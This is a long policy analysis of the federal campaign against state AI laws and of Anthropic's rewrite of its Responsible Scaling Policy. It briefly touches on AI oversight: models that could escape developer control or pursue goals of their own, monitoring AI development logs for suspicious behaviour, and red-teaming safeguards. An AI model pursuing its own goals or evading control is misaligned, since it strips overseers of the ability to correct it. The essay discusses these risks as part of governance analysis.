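Trump told the Commerce Department to list at least two kinds of state law. One kind requires AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", which was his complaint about Colorado. The other compels developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. The department could list SB 53 and the RAISE Act for the second reason if it decided that their reporting requirements unlawfully compel speech.

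In February 2026, Republican Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy tried to get the Commerce Department to list New York's RAISE Act, or at least pay attention to it. They wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the act and Colorado's law, warning of conflicting state rules (Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). This is the closest any frontier safety law is known to have come to an official listing. The department missed its March deadline, still had no list in June according to WLF, and does not appear to have published one since.

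Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* advised companies that a listing would not make a law invalid. The main direct effect of a listing would be to cut the state off from BEAD non-deployment funds, the federal broadband programme money that states do not need for building networks. States can use this money for things like training workers and connecting patients to telehealth services.

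After the federal government approved every state's building plans, about $21 billion of the $42.45 billion programme remained, partly because the Trump administration had pushed down construction costs. That is 42 times the $500 million in new money that Senator Cruz had added to his failed moratorium. New Hampshire received $18.6 million to build networks and has nearly $200 million left over, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

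No state can spend the leftover money on these other purposes yet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, has repeatedly put off its guidance:

- In March it said it needed longer to read the comments it had received, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).
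- In April Lutnick expected the guidance within a couple of months.
- In June the agency's head, Arielle Roth, promised it "this summer", as quoted in Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).
- On September 3 the agency released some of the money, but only for connecting homes and businesses that the earlier bidding had missed. It left the other uses, and the question of which states to exclude over their AI laws, to a later notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

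Six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, asked for the guidance again at the end of September. Telecompetitor reported that about 160 state legislators from both parties had also asked for the money. States with no AI laws are waiting as long as California. NTIA attributes the delay to the volume of comments and its wish to finish the building work first, though the dispute over AI may have contributed.

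California accepted its broadband grant in November while disputing some of the federal conditions. According to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026), the state wanted to keep enforcing its rules on net neutrality and on phone companies' duty to serve everyone in their area, neither of which concerns AI.

If the agency does exclude a state, the state will probably sue. The administration can argue that Congress let NTIA decide how states may use leftover funds. States can answer that Congress must state grant conditions clearly, and that the 2021 law creating the programme contained nothing about AI regulation. The condition must also have some connection to the grant's purpose. Trump told the agency to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband networks, which a commentator quoted on longform.social saw as an attempt to supply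 the missing connection. That connection is weak for frontier safety laws, because whether OpenAI publishes its risk assessments in California has very little effect on rural broadband access.

States could also argue that the condition is coercive. In 2012 the Supreme Court stopped the federal government from threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, but the broadband funds are a much smaller part of a state's budget, so this argument looks weaker. Their best argument may be that the Senate considered a similar condition in July 2025 and removed it by 99 votes to 1, so a judge might reasonably question how an agency could impose it five months later.

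### The FCC and FTC assignments

The FCC's task is the most directly relevant to frontier safety laws because it concerns a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC has 90 days to open a proceeding after the Commerce Department publishes its list, but the department has not published it. In that proceeding, the FCC only has to consider whether to adopt a standard.

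The FCC would also need the legal power to adopt a federal standard. Congress gave it authority over communications by wire and radio, which doesn't include training a model. The FCC could argue that people reach AI models through networks it oversees, but that reasoning would let it regulate almost any business with a website. A federal standard might still be useful to developers even if it didn't override state laws, because SB 53 has a clause on equivalent federal reporting rules.

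The FTC got further, voting 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The vote came sixteen weeks after the deadline, and comments were open until July 31. The FTC's reasoning, as described in Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, is that AI companies sell their products as tools for getting the best available answer, so users expect accuracy. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal is deceiving them, which federal consumer protection law forbids, even if a state law pressures the company to do it. The FTC (2026) therefore considers a state law that causes such steering "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

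The last step is the weakest because, under the commission's own theory, a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them what it has done. The notice has to be prominent, and a line in the terms of service isn't enough, according to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026). But if a clear notice is enough, the company can obey both the state and the commission, so state and federal law don't directly conflict. The FTC would then have to argue obstacle preemption, meaning that the state law defeats the purpose of the federal one. Kevin Moriarty concludes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the commission doesn't meaningfully argue for preemption. He also finds its theory of deception fairly aggressive, which is odd in a document meant to reduce AI regulation.

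Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government would make itself the judge of what is true. This worry applies much more to politically disputed questions than to, say, a credit score.

The FTC's proposed policy statement used Colorado's 2024 law as its main example, seven weeks after Colorado had replaced it. The FTC could target other state discrimination laws next, and Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) suggests those of Illinois and California. The FTC's argument is much harder to apply to frontier safety laws, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require developers to change a model's answers. The FTC also accepts that companies may limit their models to prevent cyberattacks. The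 statement was still a proposal at the end of November 2026, and even a final version would not bind a court.

### Colorado's law on AI discrimination

Colorado's 2024 AI Act deals with a different problem from SB 53. It would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. For example, if an employer's hiring software learned from the company's past hires, most of whom were men, it might rank women lower without anyone intending it to. The act aimed to make both the developer and the employer look for such bias and prevent it. Its requirements did not depend on how much computation went into a model, and it had no rules about weapons or models escaping their developers' control.

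Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 but told lawmakers he had reservations about its effect on innovation. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado in federal court on April 9, 2026. One of its claims was that the act would make developers produce "progressive ideology", in violation of their right to free speech, as Fox News reported. On April 24 the Justice Department joined the case with its own complaint, the first time the federal government had gone to court against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026).

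*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, describes two arguments the department made based on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The first is that a company can only prevent unequal results between groups by paying attention to race and sex, so the state was forcing it to discriminate. The second is that the act allowed some discrimination if the aim was to increase diversity.

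Colorado could reasonably reply to the first argument that a developer can often reduce an unequal result without treating anyone differently by race or sex, for example by dropping a question that doesn't predict job performance. Federal employment law has also restricted hiring practices with unjustified unequal effects for decades, so a broad victory for the department could have cast doubt on federal law. The second argument was narrower but may have been more dangerous for the state, because it challenged an exception in the act's text.

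Neither argument would help against a frontier safety law. SB 53 has no provision on race, sex or diversity, so even a complete victory in Colorado would have given the task force little to use in California. xAI's free speech claim could have been a more useful precedent, because frontier laws also require companies to publish information.

On the day the Justice Department intervened, Weiser agreed to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement altogether. WLF counts this as the task force's first win, and in practice it was, because companies no longer had to prepare for June 30. But the court did not decide whether the act was constitutional, and Weiser had already agreed not to enforce it.

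On May 14, Polis signed a replacement that still covers automated decisions with serious consequences for people but mainly requires notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. Moriarty explains that lawmakers also made existing federal and state civil rights laws the test for whether an AI system discriminates. This weakened the claim that Colorado was imposing its own ideology.

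Trump's order was not the only pressure behind this result. Polis had wanted a different law since the day he signed the old one, businesses had been warning of high costs, and xAI could have sued without the order. The federal complaint may have sped up the change, but Weiser agreed to a pause the day it arrived, which suggests that talks were already under way. At most, the timing supports the view that the department added to the pressure on a law that the governor was not keen to defend.

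Colorado also kept regulating AI. Within months it had a new law to protect children who use chatbots, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

### Utah's frontier safety bill

Utah is the better test of the federal campaign against frontier safety rules. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, in a legislature his party controls. The bill used the same computation and revenue thresholds as SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

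Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and, if they ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that children could foreseeably reach, a child protection plan. They would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's AI policy office within 15 days, as in California. Whistleblowers would have gained the right to sue. The main addition to SB 53's model was child protection, a subject on which the administration had said states should keep their powers.

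A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without a dissenting vote. On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore that it was "categorically opposed" to what it called "an unfixable bill". The bill died in the Senate.

The letter had no legal force. The White House could not veto the bill, and nothing in Trump's order prevented Utah from passing it. By calling the bill "unfixable," the White House also left Fiefia with nothing to negotiate. If it had objected to the whistleblower lawsuits or the reporting deadline, he could have offered to change them. The objection to the whole bill is striking because companies had already accepted very similar rules in California.

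The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump that supports the order, wants a federal framework to distinguish child safety and transparency rules from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". By that standard, HB 286 should have been one of the less objectionable state bills, because it consisted almost entirely of child safety and transparency rules.

Broadband Breakfast reported that the White House "helped stop" HB 286, which seems fair. The committee vote was unanimous, so the bill had no organised opposition there, and the letter went to the person with the most influence over what the Senate would vote on. But Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, and many bills run out of time. Without an explanation from Cullimore or his colleagues, outsiders can't tell whether the bill would otherwise have passed.

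The White House seems to have used the same method elsewhere. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the White House was stepping in to change AI bills in Republican states, and compared this to whack-a-mole. Calls and letters are much faster than the measures in the order because they need no new regulation or court case.

On June 23, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. He won the seat in November and will now join the Senate, where HB 286 died. Voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI, but Republican legislators considering similar bills can see that defying the White House on this issue didn't stop him from winning easily.

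### Court rulings, withheld money and deterrence

The order can restrain a state in three ways. A court can strike down the state's law, an agency can withhold federal funding, or legislators can be deterred from pursuing a bill. The Colorado case ended without a ruling on the law, and NTIA has not yet singled out any state for its AI laws. The only evidence so far concerns deterrence, and most of it is weak.

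According to Tech Policy Press, states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. The gap with 2025 would probably shrink, because ten of the states without a new law were still in session, but at first glance it suggests that the federal threats were working.

A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that Texas, North Dakota, Montana and Nevada hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they were unlikely to pass many AI laws in 2026 whatever Trump did. Texas and North Dakota alone had enacted 22 AI laws by July 2025, according to a table from the trade group CCIA. That is nearly twice the national fall of 12, though the two organisations may count laws differently.

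BEAD funding figures don't clearly show that the threat to broadband money deterred states from passing AI laws. States that had enacted an AI law by July had an average of $742 million in BEAD funding, compared with $921 million for the others, which is consistent with deterrence. But the others included California, which was still in session and was widely expected to pass an AI law. Tech Policy Press calculates that the pattern reverses once it does. The averages also cover each state's whole grant, while the order threatens only the part left over.

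The subjects of the new laws changed more clearly, moving towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection. The first two are among the subjects Trump wanted left to the states. Legislators may have chosen them because they looked safe from federal attack, and may also have been responding to parents worried about chatbots and residents worried about electricity bills. According to Levy's Associated Press report, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), legislators also turned to narrower bills because governors had vetoed or derailed earlier, broader ones as too hard on the industry.

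Many states were not deterred. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December, CCIA reported that state AI regulation had expanded during the year, with interest from both parties (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). CCIA has a reason to stress this growth because it wants Congress to override state laws, but it would have an equally good reason to celebrate if the order had stopped them.

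There are too few frontier safety bills for statistical analysis. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act after Trump issued his order, and signed the final amendments in March, when the task force was already at work. Illinois went further than New York or California by requiring outside audits. Utah is the only state known to have dropped a frontier safety bill after federal pressure.

New York and Illinois have Democratic governors, who lose little by annoying Trump and may even gain from it. A Republican legislative leader needs the White House's goodwill on many other issues and may not want to risk it over an AI bill. This would explain why a letter seems to have worked in Utah when an executive order had not worked in New York. It would also mean that the federal campaign is most effective in Republican states, whose support frontier safety rules would need to become a bipartisan cause.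 But one bill in one state is not enough to establish that, and Republican states kept passing other kinds of AI laws throughout the year.

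## Why Anthropic cited the political climate when it loosened its safety policy

On February 24, 2026, twelve days after the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader to oppose HB 286, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Earlier versions had committed the company to stop training or releasing models that it could not make safe enough. Version 3.0 keeps that commitment only in two narrow situations. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to a combination of three factors: tests of dangerous capabilities gave ambiguous results, the political climate was "anti-regulatory", and one company could hardly build the strongest safeguards alone.

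### What the old policy required

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, the company tested its models against capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a biological weapon. Each threshold called for a set of safeguards, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model at the weapons threshold needed ASL-3, which meant protection against persistent attempts at misuse and enough security to stop anyone but governments from stealing the model's weights. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed it.

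If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could first use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If those weren't enough, it had to withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the risk was theft. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. Weak protection against misuse could stop a release but not a training run.

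Anthropic also set higher thresholds, including substantial help to a state weapons programme and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It promised to specify the safeguards for these before it trained or deployed a model that reached them. It expected to need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by governments, but it never set out ASL-4 in detail. The pause commitment was therefore vaguest for the levels at which Anthropic was most likely to have to pause, and clearest for ASL-3, which it put in place in May 2025.

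Nobody outside the company could enforce any of this. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

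### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help an expert team create a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go further, with security that would probably have to withstand most government hackers, which is roughly what Anthropic had expected to require of itself under version 2.2.

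| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophe without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | A list of company plans, with stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| If safeguards are missing | Restrict, withdraw or delete the model, or pause training | No general duty to stop; delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
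| Security against theft by governments | Expected at the higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
| Future safety work | Fixed standards, some still undefined | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, "not hard commitments" |
| Published risk assessment | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review | Yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus a full review of some Risk Reports |

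Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, that Anthropic changed the starting point for future safeguards but did not lower any it already had. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors were careless, but it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

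The policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Anthropic first defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their level of safety before going ahead.

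Both promises leave out the situation Anthropic worries about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from them. Anthropic has also promised "a significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and costs no more, but it does not have to delay anything to do so.

In return, the public gets more information. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must assess the overall danger and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. The report also covers models used only inside the company if they are significantly riskier than the public ones. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because competitors' models make the risk unavoidable, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund write that no other frontier company explains such decisions in a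 structured way.

Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the report's redactions hide information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. It has said it wants to start sooner and is running pilots.

The Roadmap is more concrete than ASL-4 was. One goal is for Anthropic's own testers to get better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its public bug bounty participants combined. Another is to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour. By April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two goals, to launch some ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than securing a model against a government, and Anthropic replaced the launch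 goal with more detailed ones.

### How the 2023 policy relied on governments

The first RSP, published in September 2023, was partly meant to influence other companies and governments. Anthropic says it hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that similar policies would become industry standards or inform laws. It also planned that when a model reached a capability threshold, it would introduce the safeguards itself and use its test results to urge other companies and governments to require them too.

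Anthropic knew in 2023 that, at the highest thresholds, it probably could not protect its models against the most capable governments by itself. It hoped that by the time its models reached those thresholds, the danger would be obvious and governments would help. Pausing would have meant waiting for that help, and if it never came, the company would have had to wait indefinitely or change the policy.

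The plan got its first real test in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. No federal requirement followed, and in the same month the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. It was not a very fair test, though, because Anthropic reported that it could not exclude a danger, which is a much weaker warning than saying it had found one.

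Anthropic considers part of the plan a success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Anthropic credits such policies with helping inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. Legislators copied the form of the RSP, but neither state law requires ASL-3 or any other particular safeguard at any threshold, and neither includes the part of the RSP that could stop a company from training a model.

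### The ambiguous tests and the unreachable safeguards

Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be clearer. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because a model that answers questions well may be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

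Ambiguous evidence of danger is a good reason to doubt that a pause would persuade anyone. A company that stops work because it cannot rule out a catastrophe is asking its competitors to give up a great deal of money on weak evidence. Ambiguity is a much worse reason for the company to drop its own precautions. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic already had to treat a model that might have crossed the threshold as if it had.

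Anthropic bases its claim about safeguards on a study by RAND, a research organisation, that grades the security of model weights. It quotes the study's conclusion that the top grade, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But SL5 is meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing weights even when they make the theft a top priority, and Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 standard with the grade below, SL4. Anthropic's example is therefore better evidence about the safeguards it might have needed later than about the next ones it faced. The example still has some relevance, because Version 2.2 warned that a dramatic acceleration of AI research might call for more than ASL-4.

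Anthropic may still have been unable to reach SL4 in time. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to reach SL4 that quickly without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models heavily enough to have a similar effect. If he is right, keeping the old policy would have required a long pause, and Anthropic had to decide whether that was worthwhile.

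### What a pause is worth when nobody follows

An example with made-up numbers can show why the political climate matters to that decision. Suppose a pause loses Anthropic 10 units of revenue and influence but brings a gain of 50 if it leads to rules for the whole industry. If the chance of such rules is 40 percent, the expected gain is 20, so the pause has a net value of +10. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected gain is 2.5 and the net value is -7.5. The company breaks even when the chance is 20 percent.

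A hostile government and an ambiguous test both make it less likely that a pause leads to rules, and Anthropic says it faced both. That makes it hard to say how much of the decision was due to politics. Clear evidence of danger might move even an administration that dislikes regulation, and a sympathetic administration might act on weak evidence.

The sum leaves out the most obvious reason to pause: a model nobody has trained cannot be stolen or misused, and it cannot escape. If this direct reduction in risk is worth 8, the value of pausing at a 5 percent chance rises from -7.5 to +0.5, and Anthropic should pause even though it expects no one to follow.

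Anthropic argues that the direct effect of a pause may be small or even harmful. In version 3.0, it says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. If that makes the direct effect -5, the pause is worth -12.5 at a 5 percent chance and only +5 at 40 percent.

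So the disagreement is mostly about whether the direct effect of a pause by Anthropic would be good or bad, and how large it would be. The political climate doesn't determine that effect. It depends on how soon a competitor would build an equally dangerous model, and on how much Anthropic's presence at the frontier improves what other companies do. People who think Anthropic mainly speeds up the race will expect a pause to do substantial good directly, while people who think it mainly raises standards will expect direct harm.

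A commitment to pause can also reduce risk even if no pause happens. Anthropic says that fear of missing its own standard pushed it to build better filters against weapons questions. Karnofsky expects embarrassment over missed Roadmap goals to provide some of the same pressure, though he concedes that it is a weaker incentive than having to stop training.

### How hostile the climate was

In February 2026 the Trump administration was hostile to safety rules for frontier AI, as the White House letter to Utah had just shown, and Congress was not close to passing a frontier safety law.

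"Anti-regulatory" poorly describes the rest of the country. The Senate had rejected the ban on state laws, California and New York had adopted frontier safety laws, and four in five adults in Gallup's 2025 poll had favoured safety rules even if they slowed development. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic says more precisely that safety discussions "have yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

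Anthropic's argument depends on the narrower claim. A pause could work as Anthropic hoped only if somebody imposed strict safeguards on every frontier developer. Poll support for "rules" doesn't establish support for safeguards that strict, since people can want rules without wanting ones that would halt a training run. Even states friendly to regulation had refused to go that far. The governors of California and New York had both rejected a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk. A state also could not have bound Chinese developers working only in China.

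Anthropic also helped shape this climate. It did more to support regulation than its main competitors, and announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action in the same month as version 3.0. But the rules it helped to pass were weak, and it gave only qualified support, or none, to SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, the two bills that came closest to the old RSP.

Williams and Freund think that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for stronger rules than it appeared to be doing in early 2026 if only regulation can solve the problem and existing regulation is too weak. They acknowledge that the political environment makes this difficult.

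The rewrite could make strong regulation less likely. Legislators find it easier to require what companies already do, as California's did with published frameworks. Before February, while Anthropic, the leading safety-minded company, still had a commitment to pause, a legislator could more easily present a mandatory version as something the industry had accepted. Karnofsky makes the fair counterpoint that legislators can also learn from the change that companies won't keep the risk low by themselves and that transparency laws are not enough.

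### Competition, and changes that came before Trump

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a simpler explanation in an interview when the policy came out. He said it made little sense to commit to stopping alone while competitors raced ahead. This is compatible with the political explanation, because regulation is the usual remedy when competition makes everyone less careful. But competition would have been a reason to drop the commitment under almost any government without a strict law, including Biden's.

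The dates support Kaplan's emphasis. The first RSP let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace the much broader exception for careless competitors to the second version, which took effect on October 15, 2024. Biden was still president, his executive order was in force, and the election was three weeks away. (Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 two weeks earlier, so the climate was hardly ideal.)

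Anthropic had dropped another promise before the rewrite. In 2023 it committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not done so when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. The change was public, in a marked-up document linked from the company's website, though few people would have looked for it. Anthropic later added that it had defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete noted that the original promise also covered detailed tests to give early warning of them.

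In Karnofsky's account, too, politics was more a background condition than a trigger. Speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, he has said that he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month after Trump took office, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by the time the new policy appeared. He was mainly trying to fix what he saw as design faults in the old one. He was sad about the politics, but he thought the new RSP was better in its own right.

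The federal political climate therefore explains why Anthropic expected no help from Washington, but not why it wanted more freedom, since it had started giving itself more while Biden was president.

### The objection that the promise was made for these conditions

A commitment to pause is only useful if it holds when a company would rather not pause. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and that governments are slow, conditions in which other companies could be expected not to pause. Critics say that dropping the commitment once those conditions became uncomfortable defeats its purpose.

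Version 2.2 makes the objection stronger because it already contained a procedure for this problem. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without adequate protection, but it would have had to admit the danger publicly and campaign for regulation. Anthropic instead rewrote the policy, so it did not have to show that this exception applied. In doing so, it said that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

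Karnofsky answers that the RSP was never meant to bind the company so tightly. Anthropic could always revise it, and a unilateral pause was not one of the main aims when he helped develop the idea. He accepts that many people had the opposite impression and that Anthropic is responsible for that. His answer is a reasonable defence of the change, but it is less convincing as a defence of the previous two years, when the company benefited from looking more committed than it was. Version 2.2 opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and readers had good reason to take that literally.

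He also argues that the old policy made honest risk assessment harder. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could shut down the company's main business, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. He says he felt this pressure but doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of it.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure was about to grow. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company, which was one of the policy's thresholds. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Crossing the lower threshold would not have forced a pause, although the timing may look suspicious. It required ASL-3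 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 even though it had said the model did not reach the threshold.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the third option because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and because they thought relying on the exception would tempt the company to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small.

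Version 3.0 still lets Anthropic justify a dangerous model by pointing to competitors, although the board and the Trust now have to approve. Admitting that a commitment is weak is better than pretending it is strong, but Anthropic could also have made an honest commitment that was weaker than its old one and stronger than the one it chose. Williams and Freund suggest setting minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Anthropic could have done either without any action by competitors or governments.

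### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

By the time Anthropic rewrote its policy, its two main competitors had already made their safeguards depend on what other developers did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

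Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser than OpenAI's framework. It presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI's framework, it doesn't require the company to keep stronger safeguards than a careless developer.

Like Anthropic's old footnote, OpenAI's clause sets a high standard but allows exceptions. OpenAI's is stricter in one respect, because Anthropic never promised to remain safer than the competitor that triggered the exception. Version 3.0 is closer to Google's approach, but it specifies when Anthropic would do more.

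If these clauses let each company relax its safeguards when it believes a competitor has done so, one company's mistaken belief could lead all of them to relax. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation offers some protection against this. Anthropic's clause offers less, because it requires the company to do more only when it has strong evidence that competitors are careful, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell. When the evidence was unclear, Anthropic's old policy kept the strong safeguards in place, but the new one only recommends them.

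Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding Risk Reports or Roadmaps. The clauses from 2025 show that some of this weakening happened before the rewrite, so Anthropic, which had hoped to lead the industry, was partly following it.

### The Pentagon dispute

On the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave the company until that Friday to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Many people wondered whether the company had loosened the policy to please the Pentagon, but Anthropic denied a link.

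The denial is believable. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions on how customers could use its models, which are in its usage policy and contracts. The RSP concerns whether a model is safe enough to train and release, so removing the pause commitment gave the military nothing it had asked for. Anthropic also refused to lift the two restrictions in dispute. According to Karnofsky, the rewrite had been under way for a year.

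The dispute is still relevant to the argument about politics because a company's pause is most likely to lead to regulation if the government trusts the company, and this administration was threatening to punish Anthropic for setting limits on its technology. In the hypothetical calculation above, this lowers the chance of industry-wide rules more for Anthropic than for a competitor on better terms with the White House. The administration was, however, willing to restrain AI in at least one case later in the year, when it made Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5.

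### Four revisions in less than five months

Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic had given up pausing altogether. In version 3.1, on April 2, the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that was appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when the policy doesn't require it. This is a useful statement of intent, but it adds no obligation, since any company is free to stop work on its own product.

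Some of the other revisions strengthened the policy. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, so Anthropic no longer has sole control over whether a review takes place. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the need to protect sensitive information. As a result, fewer people can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

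Anthropic also twice revised the threshold for automated AI research, which determines when its remaining promises to delay apply. The July version covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also covers a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation and looks likely to accelerate further. A steady rate doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

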